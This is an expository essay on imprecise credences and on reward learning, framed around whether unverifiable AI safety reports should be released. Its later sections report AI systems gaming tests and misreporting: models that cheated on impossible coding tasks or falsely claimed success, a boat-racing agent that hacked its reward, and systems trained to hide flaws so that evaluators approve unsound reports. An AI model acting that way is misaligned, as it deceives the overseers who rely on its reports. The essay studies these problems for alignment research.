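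A less obvious weakness of the worst-case rule is that its result can depend on values that the agent's choice doesn't affect. Suppose releasing a sound report is worth 1, releasing an unsound one is worth −3.25, and withholding is worth 0. The lowest expected value of release is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3.25 = −0.0625, so the rule favours withholding. Now suppose instead that readers have a problem that a sound report would solve, so that releasing a sound report is worth 0 and withholding it is worth −1. The lowest expected value is then −0.8125 for release and −0.875 for withholding, so the rule favours release. Under each member, the expected advantage of release over withholding is the same in both cases, so maximality and E-admissibility give the same answer in both.

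### Elga's two bets

Elga's main argument against imprecise credences is about choices made in sequence. An agent who cares only about money knows that it will be offered two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other, with no new evidence about H in between.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

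Elga thinks refusing both bets is plainly irrational, because accepting both guarantees $5. An agent with a precise credence x in H will always want at least one of them, since bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x, which is positive if x is below 0.6, and bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10, which is positive if x is above 0.4. But if the agent's credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A runs from −5 to 12.5 and that of B from −7.5 to 10. Under maximality or E-admissibility, each bet is then optional when the agent considers it alone, so the agent may refuse both.

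A defender of imprecise credences could say that refusing A changes the agent's beliefs. The agent would discard every member that gave H a probability below 0.6, and would then have to accept B. Elga objects that nobody should change their mind without evidence. On this proposal, someone unsure about the weather would have to become confident of rain after putting on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket.

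The agent could instead keep the same beliefs but plan to accept B if it refuses A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. After refusing A, she has the same beliefs and faces the same possible gains and losses from B as if nobody had offered her A. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in one case and leave it optional in the other. He raises the same objection to the idea that a sequence of choices can be irrational even when each choice is permissible. He also thinks that a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Supporters of resolute choice disagree, partly because people who keep to their plans often end up better off.

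Levi accepts that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their point that a parallel argument would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems implausible. The encyclopedia adds that a lack of good decision rules would not show that credal sets are a bad model of belief. That is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't much help an organisation that has to decide about the reports.

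### Looking ahead to the next choice

Elga at first thought that the worst-case rule also allowed an agent to refuse both bets. He withdrew the claim after Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that the agent can look ahead. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, also defend the rule against Elga's argument. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the calculation for a credence that ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.

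| What the agent did about A | Lowest expected value if it accepts B | Lowest expected value if it refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5 | −5 |
| Refused | −7.5 | 0 |

An agent will accept B if it has accepted A and refuse it otherwise. If the agent knows this in advance, the decision about A is a choice between a certain $5 and nothing, so the agent accepts A and then B. Elga's objection about Sally does not apply, because someone who already holds A can accept B without risk, whereas B on its own might lose money.

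Chandler proves that an agent following the worst-case rule will accept at least one of the bets whatever its range of credences, provided it knows that it will remember its first choice, keep its beliefs and follow the same rule. If its lowest credence in H is above 0.4, the agent will accept B even after refusing A. If its lowest credence is 0.4 or less, refusing A is worth at most 0 in the worst case and accepting A is worth at least 5, so it will accept A. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still permit refusing both bets. These rules may permit either choice about B, so the agent cannot predict its choice from the rule alone.

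Mahtani objects that people with imprecise credences cannot usually predict their own bets. Someone who glimpses a large jar of sweets and has to say whether it holds at least 150 might answer on a whim, and could easily have answered differently. Similarly, someone whose credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8 might pay 45 cents for a $1 ticket on rain and then turn down the same offer five minutes later. Mahtani thinks this instability is typical of imprecise credences, so a theory that makes every bet predictable describes them wrongly.

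The objection is strong against the worst-case rule as a description of how ordinary people choose, but weaker against recommending the rule. An organisation can write the rule into its procedures and know exactly what it will do next, even though its evidence about the reports remains as poor as before.

### A vague credence and a definite mistake

Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, thinks an agent needs no special decision rule. On this view, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected value according to its credence, but it may be vague what that credence is. A claim about the agent is definitely true only if it is true under every member of the credal set.

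Suppose the agent refuses both of Elga's bets. If its credence in H is above 0.6, refusing B was a mistake, and if it is below 0.4, refusing A was. If the credence is between 0.4 and 0.6, both refusals were mistakes. So the agent definitely made a mistake, although there may be no fact about which refusal was the mistake. This also resolves Sally's case, because rationality requires the same thing of her whether or not anyone offered her A, even though what it requires is indeterminate.

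Roberts can therefore condemn refusing both bets without a separate rule for sequences. However, the theory often provides no guidance when somebody needs it. It implies that there is no fact about whether releasing the graded reports is permissible, and that an organisation which releases them has neither definitely made a mistake nor definitely avoided one.

### White's liberal and conservative bettors

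White raises a related problem about how Mark should bet in the coin game once his credence in heads has widened to the range from 0 to 1. White objects to both a liberal policy, which lets Mark accept any bet with a positive expected value under at least one member of his credal set, and a conservative policy, which lets him accept only bets with a positive expected value under every member.

Suppose Mark can bet on heads for each of a thousand painted fair coins, winning $15 for heads and losing $10 for tails. The conservative policy turns down every bet, although together they would almost certainly earn him about $2,500. If he would instead win $10 for heads and lose $15 for tails, the liberal policy lets him accept all thousand bets, although together they would almost certainly lose him about $2,500.

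Mark could avoid both results by committing himself before he looks at the coins, while every member of his set still gives heads a probability of 1/2. But then he would have a reason not to look, even though looking is free.

Refusing bets on unfamiliar questions seems sensible, which may make conservative betting look better than it is. *shady gambles* (2008), a blog post by a supporter of White's argument, offers another explanation for the refusal. Suppose someone with no evidence about a proposition is offered a bet that wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. With a credence of 1/2 they should apparently accept, but if they made a policy of accepting such bets, better-informed dealers could exploit them. They may therefore refuse because they are wary of the dealer, not because their credence is imprecise. This would explain caution about the graded reports only if someone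 was acting as the dealer by trying to get unsound reports released.

### Paying to stay ignorant

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with precise credences never expects to do better by avoiding free evidence. Evidence is free if obtaining it uses up nothing the agent values and learning it does not itself change the value of the outcomes, as learning the end of a novel might. Without the evidence, the agent has to choose a single act to cover every possible finding. With the evidence, it can choose the best act for each finding. The average value of these choices cannot be lower than the highest average value that any single act has across the findings.

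Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Somebody flips a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without knowing the urn, the agent should take the bet, which has an expected value of 1. If the agent can find out which urn it is before betting, the expected value rises to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, because the agent will bet only if the urn is X.

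Now suppose the agent knows only that the two urns hold ten marbles each, and ten black and ten white marbles altogether. The probability of black is still exactly 1/2, so the bet is still worth 1. But once the agent learns which urn it is, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet ranges from −1 to 3. An agent following the worst-case rule then refuses the bet and gets 0. If the agent foresees this, it will pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

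Good's theorem still holds for each member of the set. Consider the member that gives black a probability of 0.9 if the marble comes from X and 0.1 if it comes from Y. An agent with only this probability function would plan to bet on X and not on Y, which has an expected value of

0.5 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1) = 1.3.

That is better than betting without the information. The theorem fails for the whole set because the agent will not carry out this plan. After learning the urn, it instead chooses by the worst case across all members.

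The same thing can happen with the batch of reports, half of which someone deliberately spoiled. Suppose releasing a sound report gains 3 and releasing a spoiled one loses 1. Before the grader judges a report, releasing it has an expected value of 1. Afterwards the expected value ranges from −1 to 3, whether the grader approved or rejected the report. An organisation that followed the worst-case rule would therefore give up some value to avoid seeing an untested grader's verdicts.

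The worst-case rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, and Elga counts this against it. Bradley and Steele prefer maximality, a permissive rule that sometimes allows such payments but never requires them. However, maximality also allows an agent to refuse both of Elga's bets, which the worst-case rule never does.

*Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) identifies another sense in which agents with imprecise credences value evidence, which is that they defer to their better-informed selves. An agent "definitely wants" a bet if the bet has a positive expected value under every member of its credal set. Molinari proves that an agent definitely wants a bet now, on the supposition that its informed self would definitely want it. This is because each member gives the bet a positive expected value for every finding that would make the informed self definitely want it, so the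 average over those findings is also positive.

Molinari also states the result in terms of a sealed box. The agent chooses one of two options as a default. The box contains the other option if the informed self would definitely prefer it, and the default if not. If the informed self might prefer the other option, the agent definitely prefers the box to the default.

The box helps explain what goes wrong in the urn example. Suppose the default is to take the bet. Learning the urn never makes the agent definitely prefer refusing, so the box contains the bet and the agent loses nothing. The worst-case rule in effect changes the default to refusing once the credence has widened. An organisation could prevent this by deciding in advance to release each report from the half-spoiled batch unless the verdict made release worse under every probability in the set. But it would have to keep to that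 decision after the verdict, when the worst-case rule would require withholding. Molinari's result covers only choices between two options, and it does not rule out paying to avoid evidence.

### Stakes that nobody observes

Most of these arguments use bets, and nobody could settle a bet on whether a graded report is sound. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets that pay $100 if a particular report is sound. Nobody can establish that it is, so no ticket will ever pay, and the tickets are worth nothing. Tickets that pay if the report is unsound are worth nothing for the same reason. Walley's buying prices would therefore be $0 for both tickets, whatever the buyer believes. To measure the buyer's beliefs, we would have to ask what they would pay if somebody could settle the bet.

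Such a ticket never pays out, but releasing the report has consequences even if nobody observes them. An organisation that relies on an unsound safety report may build a more dangerous system than it would have built without the report. Nobody can measure the difference, because nobody can see the system it would have built, but the people exposed to the danger are still worse off. An expected value calculation includes this loss in full. The distant effects of a donation likewise matter to a donor even if nobody can measure them.

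Elga's argument needs payoffs that are realised, but nobody has to observe them. Suppose the organisation can also fund a rival line of research, which gains 4.1 if the report is unsound and loses 0.9 if it is sound. The expected value of funding it runs from −0.275 to 0.35, so maximality permits either funding it or not, just as it permits either releasing or withholding. If the organisation both releases and funds the rival research, it gains 0.1 whether or not the report is sound. If it does neither, it gives up that certain gain, and it can work this out without grading the report.

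Good's theorem requires only evidence that might change what the agent does, and that evidence need not include a label. Once the approval rate is known, further approvals cannot change the expected share of sound reports under any member of the set. They are therefore worth nothing for this decision, and an organisation has no reason to seek or avoid them. White's objection to conservative betting does not apply here, because an organisation that does not know how often reports are sound can withhold them without turning down a gain it knows to be almost certain.

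If nobody observes the payoffs, however, an agent cannot use experience to correct a badly chosen rule. An organisation that gives the best case a weight of 0.5 and releases a thousand reports will have the same records whether it has lost 250 or gained 375.

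## What remains unknown about a reward after all the feedback is in?

Developers who train an AI system to write such reports have a similar problem, because they have to give the system a goal but can react only to what they see. They commonly train such systems with reinforcement learning, in which a reward function assigns a number to each step the system takes. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Hardly anyone could write down a reward function for good research, so developers often use reward learning, which means inferring the function from people's demonstrations or judgements.

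The feasible rewards are all the reward functions compatible with the feedback that a learner has received or could receive. They form an identified set, like the possible shares of sound reports. Some differences between feasible rewards don't affect what the system should do, but others reverse it.

### What comparisons reveal

A popular kind of feedback comes from showing an evaluator two reports, A and B, and asking which is better. The usual model allows for mistakes, which are more frequent when the reports are close in value. If r is the reward, then

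P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))].

The second form contains only the difference between the rewards. If A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, the evaluator prefers A 88% of the time. If they are worth 103 and 101, the figure is still 88%, because adding a constant to both rewards multiplies every term in the first fraction by the same factor. No number of comparisons will distinguish these two reward functions, but the same report scores higher under both.

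The learner can use the evaluator's mistakes to estimate how far apart the rewards are. Suppose poor, fair and excellent reports are worth 0, 1 and 2 under one reward function, and 0, 1 and 10 under another. An evaluator who never made mistakes would rank the reports the same way under both. An evaluator who follows the formula would prefer excellent to fair 73% of the time under the first function and over 99.9% of the time under the second. The size of these gaps matters if the system has to take risks. A method that produces an excellent report 20% of the time, and otherwise a poor one, has an expected reward of 0.4 under the first function and 2 under the second. A method that always produces a fair report has an expected reward of 1 under both.

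Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. They add that this depends heavily on evaluators making exactly the kind of mistakes the model assumes.

### Potential shaping

Rewards spread over several steps can differ in a less obvious way. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state the system can be in. It then changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by adding

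γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to each later step. States that end the task have a potential of zero.

Suppose a system can either check a draft report before submitting it or submit it immediately. Let γ be 0.9, and give the draft a potential of 2 and the checked report a potential of 10.

| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Check the draft | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
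| Submit the checked report | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Submit the draft unchecked | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |

The original function rewards only submission, while the shaped function rewards checking and gives nothing for submitting the checked report. But checking first yields a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original function and 7 under the shaped one, while submitting immediately yields 5 and 3. Shaping lowers both totals by 2, the potential of the starting state, because each later potential is added once and subtracted once. The best policy therefore stays the same, as Ng and colleagues proved in general in 1999.

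An evaluator who compares only complete runs from this starting point cannot help the learner choose between the two functions. Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of feedback could not determine even with unlimited data. In every row of the table, rewards for steps that cannot happen also remain unknown.

| Feedback | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Exact total reward of each complete run | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at every start |
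| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of runs | Nothing more |
| Demonstrations in which costlier mistakes are rarer | Any potential shaping, and any shift of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keeps its average the same |
| Perfect demonstrations that include every best action | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

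All these kinds of feedback determine the best policy for the environment in which the learner collected them. That policy remains best however an agent spreads its credence over the remaining rewards, even if it uses a credal set containing every possible distribution over them. A precise credence would therefore have no practical use in that environment.

### Ambiguity that changes the best policy

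The same uncertainty can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes during training, and the true reward is 1 for each. Demonstrations cannot rule out a reward function that assigns 11 to the first outcome and −9 to the second, because the average is still 1. If the first outcome later happens 60% of the time, the action is still worth 1 under the true function but 3 under the other. A learner with the wrong function would then prefer this action to a safe alternative worth 2.

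Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result for rewards that depend on outcomes. Wherever the probabilities of the outcomes have changed, reward functions that fit the demonstrations perfectly can give the actions any expected rewards. Demonstrations from several environments can reduce this ambiguity, as can combining data sources that leave different aspects of the reward undetermined.

All these results assume that the learner has the right model of how people produce the feedback. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this assumption unrealistic, since a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology. They cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them. It is hard to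 know how wrong the model is when nobody can check the quantity being inferred.

### Soundness and belief

Consider two rewards for writing reports. The soundness reward is 1 if a report is sound and 0 otherwise. The belief reward is 1 if the evaluator believes the report is sound and 0 otherwise.

| Report | Soundness reward | Belief reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and clear | 1 | 1 |
| Obviously flawed | 0 | 0 |
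| Flawed in a way the evaluator misses | 0 | 1 |
| Sound, but the evaluator finds it unconvincing | 1 | 0 |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of report, both rewards fit them perfectly. But the best policy may depend on which one the system optimizes. Suppose a careful method produces a clear, sound report 60% of the time and an obviously flawed one otherwise. A second method never produces a sound report, but hides the flaws well enough to convince the evaluator 90% of the time. The careful method has an expected reward of 0.6 under both rewards. The second method's expected reward is 0 if the reward is for soundness and 0.9 if it is for the evaluator's belief.

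In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse the closely related problem of how to train an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. In their main example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can grade its answers about these measurements, but they have no record of sunshine. An honest system would give its best guess about the sunshine, while another might give whatever answer the evaluators would accept as true. Both could get perfect marks on every question the developers can grade.

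Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy can guarantee an honest system if it relies on feedback and considers only the system's behaviour, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem does not imply that training will usually produce a system that isn't honest, or rule out methods that examine how a system works internally.

This problem is urgent because developers want AI systems to do hard-to-supervise research, where the last two rows of the table may be common. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely test a powerful system by letting it act where it could do serious harm. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how far the results carry over, a task they may increasingly leave to AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' tests of two models that have since been replaced. On impossible coding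 tasks, one tried to cheat 45% of the time, and the other falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People could catch those cases because the tasks had checkable answers.

Developers could train systems on easier tasks and hope that good performance carries over, or divide hard tasks into parts that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues think both approaches need more work. The first needs a way to predict performance on tasks that nobody can grade. In the second, some parts may still be hard to judge, and combining the answers requires knowing how their errors are related.

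### Modelling the evaluator

Suppose the training data include convincing reports with hidden flaws, and evaluators approve them. A learner that assumes evaluators see every flaw will conclude that they do not mind the hidden flaws. A learner that assumes evaluators care about soundness but sometimes miss flaws can explain the same approvals as mistakes.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback with an explicit model of what the evaluator believes. In their theory, a rating is the sum of the values of the features that the evaluator thinks are present. The true value is the same sum for the features that are actually present. One of their examples is a block of code with a security vulnerability that the evaluator misses.

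Suppose other ratings show that the evaluator values working code at 1. The evaluator then rates a working block of code 1, even though it contains a vulnerability. The learner wants to know v, the value the evaluator places on vulnerabilities.

| What the learner takes to have happened | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The evaluator saw the vulnerability | 1 + v = 1, so v = 0 |
| The evaluator missed it | v could be anything |
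| The evaluator missed it, but noticed one in a similar block and rated that block −4 | 1 + v = −4, so v = −5 |

The same rating of 1 therefore leads to different conclusions. In the second row, the feasible rewards include one that encourages the system to add vulnerabilities. In the third row, the learner can work out that the first block is worth −4, although the evaluator rated it 1. Lang and Forré show that, in cases like this, a learner with an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs can recover the right reward from partly mistaken feedback.

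But the ratings do not show that the model is accurate. The third row could also occur if the evaluator saw both vulnerabilities and objects only to those that other people would notice. Lang and Forré acknowledge that many belief models can represent the same feedback, and for much of the paper they treat the true one as known. They later relax this assumption by letting the learner use a broader model, provided that it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and that the feedback still determines a single answer. They offer a preliminary proposal for building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system.

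Even a correct value for v would not be enough to grade a new report. If hidden flaws are worth −5, someone still has to determine whether the report contains one, and nobody can do that for the graded reports. The belief model can help discover what evaluators want, but it does not provide the missing labels.

Evaluators may also disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports that experts who rated how well AI responses handled boundaries had an agreement score of only 0.087, where 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. The study concludes that an individual label was more likely to reflect the rater's framework than the quality of the response. A learner would then need a model of each rater, since an average of their ratings may not match any rater's judgement.

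### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward from the reward that an agent observes, which may be wrong in some states. In one of their examples, a system trained on a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, although it lost every race.

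"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if there are no limits on how the observed reward can be wrong, no policy can do well in every case. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every case with true reward R, there is another with true reward 1 − R in which the corruption produces the same observations. A policy can't tell the two cases apart, so if it earns 7 over ten rounds in one, it earns 3 in the other. If the best policy for each case would earn 10, this policy falls short by 3 in the first and by 7 in the second. The two shortfalls add up to 10 for any policy, so the larger one can't be below 5.

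Limiting the corruption may not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment in which at most two states are corrupt, most states have fairly high rewards, and the agent can move freely. A Bayesian agent that tries to work out the true reward will eventually settle in the state that looks best given its prior. But its observations are also consistent with that state having the lowest true reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, the agent could lose 0.9 per round indefinitely. This is a worst case, so an agent with a well-chosen prior may still do well on average.

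The agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward from other states. One observation from a state known to be reliable is enough. Otherwise, if at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote over observations from more than 2q states gives the true reward, so five are enough when at most two are corrupt. Several graders could do the same for a report only if there were a known limit on how many of them could be wrong at once.

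### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019), an agent values something it does not directly observe. In one example, it repeatedly chooses between two actions. One action always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the states look identical. The agent doesn't know which action is better and can't find out by trying them.

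Suppose the agent thinks the two possibilities equally likely, starts in a state worth 1/2, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round. Every policy then has an expected total of 5, whereas an agent that knew the good action would get 9.5. An agent with even slightly more credence in one possibility would choose the same action forever and could never discover a mistake.

Kosoy proposes excluding such rewards and allowing only those that some experiment could estimate, even if the experiment is expensive or disturbs what the agent is trying to preserve. This would exclude a reward that depends on a difference with no observable consequences. It would not clearly exclude a reward for the soundness of a safety report, because releasing the system might reveal that the report was wrong. But an experiment that risks a catastrophe is no use to people deciding whether to release the system,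 so soundness can meet Kosoy's condition and still be uncheckable for them.

The usual methods of exploration are also less effective when rewards are unseen. Many algorithms optimistically assign high estimates to options they have little data on, so they tend to try those options and correct the estimates. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) warns that this can lead to poor behaviour when some rewards are unobservable. In Kosoy's example, an optimistic agent would never receive the observation that could correct its estimate.

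### Are soundness and belief evidentially symmetric?

Kosoy's two possibilities differ only in which action has which label, so equal credences seem reasonable. The soundness and belief rewards may fit a set of ratings equally well, but this means only that the ratings do not change the odds between them. The two rewards are evidentially symmetric only if the rest of the evidence also favors neither.

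*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives reasons to doubt that simplicity favours soundness, even though the belief reward depends on a particular evaluator's limitations. The paper treats a person's behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Someone who keeps winning at chess may want to win and be good at it, but someone who wants to lose and is systematically terrible at losing would make the same moves. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little extra description, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as a reward for doing whatever the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about people's values or rationality that it cannot get from observing their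 behaviour.

A similar argument applies to the evaluators. A full explanation of their ratings has to list the flaws they miss, whether they value soundness or the appearance of soundness. The list describes the planner in the first case and the reward in the second, so the two explanations may be almost equally long. And for an AI system that has already learned a great deal about human judgement, predicting an evaluator's opinion could be easier than finding out whether a report is sound.

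Knowing how the ratings came about is more informative, but how much it helps depends on the question. One question is what the evaluators wanted. If they were told to approve sound reports, and they withdraw their approval when someone points out a flaw, that is strong evidence that they wanted soundness. The evidence is weaker if they defend their verdicts after learning of the flaw, or if they never agreed on what a good report was.

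The other question is what the trained system has learned to pursue. Whenever an evaluator approves a flawed report during training, the system is rewarded for a report that the evaluator believes but that is not sound. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval will concentrate a system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This favours the belief reward. Removing mistaken approvals from the data would make this less of a concern, but developers can remove only the mistakes they find. If the remaining ratings are all correct, training favours neither reward directly, and the answer depends on how the system generalises.

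A developer can have good reason to think that the evaluators wanted sound answers and also that the system learned to convince them. Neither conclusion justifies giving the two possible rewards equal credence, and neither does the fact that both fit the ratings equally well. The developer may still be unable to say how strong these reasons are, particularly for new tasks where nobody can measure the evaluators' mistakes.

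Some choices do not require a precise credence. Suppose an agent has credence p that it should pursue the soundness reward and credence 1 − p that it should pursue the belief reward. The careful method from earlier is worth 0.6 under either reward, and the deceptive one has an expected value of 0.9(1 − p), so the careful method is better whenever p is above 1/3. A credence range of 0.4 to 0.9 would settle that choice, but a range of 0.2 to 0.9 would not.

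## Do agents that plan against a set of possible rewards do better?

An agent can choose between the careful and the deceptive method without any credence by applying the worst-case rule to the rewards themselves. The careful method is worth 0.6 under both the soundness reward and the belief reward, while the deceptive method could be worth 0, so the agent chooses the careful one. Researchers have built several kinds of agent that plan in roughly this way, and usually test them on problems where the experimenter knows the true reward. This makes the agents easy to judge but limits what the results imply for uncheckable quantities.

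### Choosing for the worst feasible reward

Most reward-learning algorithms pick one feasible reward more or less arbitrarily and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every feasible reward. Each piece of feedback becomes a constraint on the true reward. For example, if a person prefers one run to another, the true reward must give the preferred run at least as high a total. The designer then states what the learned reward is for and defines a loss that measures how badly an answer would serve that purpose if a particular reward were true.

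| Intended use | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A policy | How far its expected reward falls short of the best possible |
| Imitating somebody | A policy | The gap between its expected reward and theirs |
| Measuring a preference between two policies | A number | Its distance from the true difference in expected reward |

Finally, the method finds each answer's largest possible loss across the feasible rewards and chooses the answer with the smallest such loss.

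In planning, the loss is usually called regret, and minimising the largest regret can give a different result from the worst-case rule. The careful method has a regret of 0 under the soundness reward and 0.3 under the belief reward, while the deceptive method has regrets of 0.6 and 0. The careful method has the smaller maximum, but an agent can also choose between the two at random. If it used the deceptive method a third of the time, its regret would be 0.2 under both rewards, so an agent that minimises its largest regret would sometimes deceive. An agent that follows the worst-case rule would not, because the mixture could be worth as little as 0.4.

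Regret has one clear advantage over worst-case value, because comparisons determine a reward only up to an added constant. Adding a constant to one of the feasible rewards can change which option has the highest worst-case value, but it cannot change any option's regret.

Lazzati and Metelli also wrote an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that measures how strongly somebody prefers one policy to another. It estimates how often each policy reaches each situation, then searches the feasible rewards for the smallest difference between the policies, m, and the largest, M. The midpoint, (M + m)/2, is the answer with the smallest worst-case error, (M − m)/2.

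In their experiment, a simulated person called Alice values balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. She prefers always steering right to always steering left by 0.39. Rob-ReL received one demonstration and five comparisons consistent with these values. Given this feedback, the difference between the two policies could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated it as the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Rob-ReL's actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback had not established which policy Alice preferred.

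Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error is at most half the width of the true range plus a margin the user chooses. The data and computation required grow only polynomially as the problem gets larger or the margin gets smaller. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies all the constraints with room to spare. More data about the policies can shrink the margin, but shrinking the range takes more feedback, such as another comparison that rules out some of the remaining rewards. The same calculation puts the share of graded reports that are sound at 0.8125, with an error of at most 0.0625, provided that the false-approval rate is between 0.1 and 0.5.

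### Rewards that resemble a proxy

A set of rewards can also come from a proxy, which is a reward that somebody wrote down as an approximation of what they want. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy in the situations that a reference policy visits. The agent maximises its lowest expected reward across that set. If the correlation is r, and P is the agent's expected proxy reward in standard units, the agent's true gain over the reference policy is at least

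rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

where χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often among four ways of writing a report. The proxy scores the first two 1 and the others −1, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.8. An agent that always uses the first way gets a proxy reward of 1, but its true reward could be 0.05 standard deviations below the reference policy's. An agent that alternates between the first two ways gets the same proxy reward, and its true reward is guaranteed to be 0.8 standard deviations above the reference policy's. The correlation fixes the average true reward of the first two ways, so if one is lower, the other must be higher by the same amount.

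In five test environments, Liu and colleagues found that their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. This is partly expected, because they trained their agents for the worst case. Their agents also had higher average rewards across a large range of correlations.

The correlation does not constrain the rewards of actions that the reference policy never takes, so the set includes rewards that make those actions arbitrarily bad. The guarantee therefore covers only policies that avoid them. An agent that did research this way could change how often it used existing methods but could not try a new one. Somebody also has to choose the correlation, because measuring how well a proxy tracks soundness requires labels.

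### Infra-Bayesian agents

A Bayesian agent can become confidently wrong if none of its hypotheses is true. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, lets a single hypothesis consist of a set of probability distributions. The agent averages over possibilities when it has grounds for giving them weights, and plans for the worst case when it has no such grounds (Knightian uncertainty).

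The theory also has its own update rule. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of the reward it would have expected in the cases that did not happen, whereas ordinary conditionalization discards whatever the evidence has ruled out. Each member of the set carries this expected reward as an offset.

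The offset can remove the incentive to avoid free evidence. In Bradley and Steele's example of two equally likely urns, an agent that follows the worst-case rule refuses a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white once it learns which urn the marble comes from. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent plans to bet whichever urn comes up, and then learns that it is urn X. For a member that gives black a probability of x in urn X and 1 − x in urn Y, the two parts of the plan are worth

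urn X, which came up: ½ × (4x − 1)
urn Y, which did not: ½ × (3 − 4x).

The plan's two parts add up to 1 whatever x is, so the agent still values the plan at 1 and takes the bet. If it refused the bet, only the second part would remain, and that could be worth as little as −½.

Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options called arms. In one test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism sets new probabilities every round, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4.

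The comparison agents were Bayesian, and each was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. An agent certain of 0.7 and 0.4 chooses the first arm. If the probabilities were really 0.3 and 0.8, it would lose 0.5 per round compared with the best choice. The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 per round.

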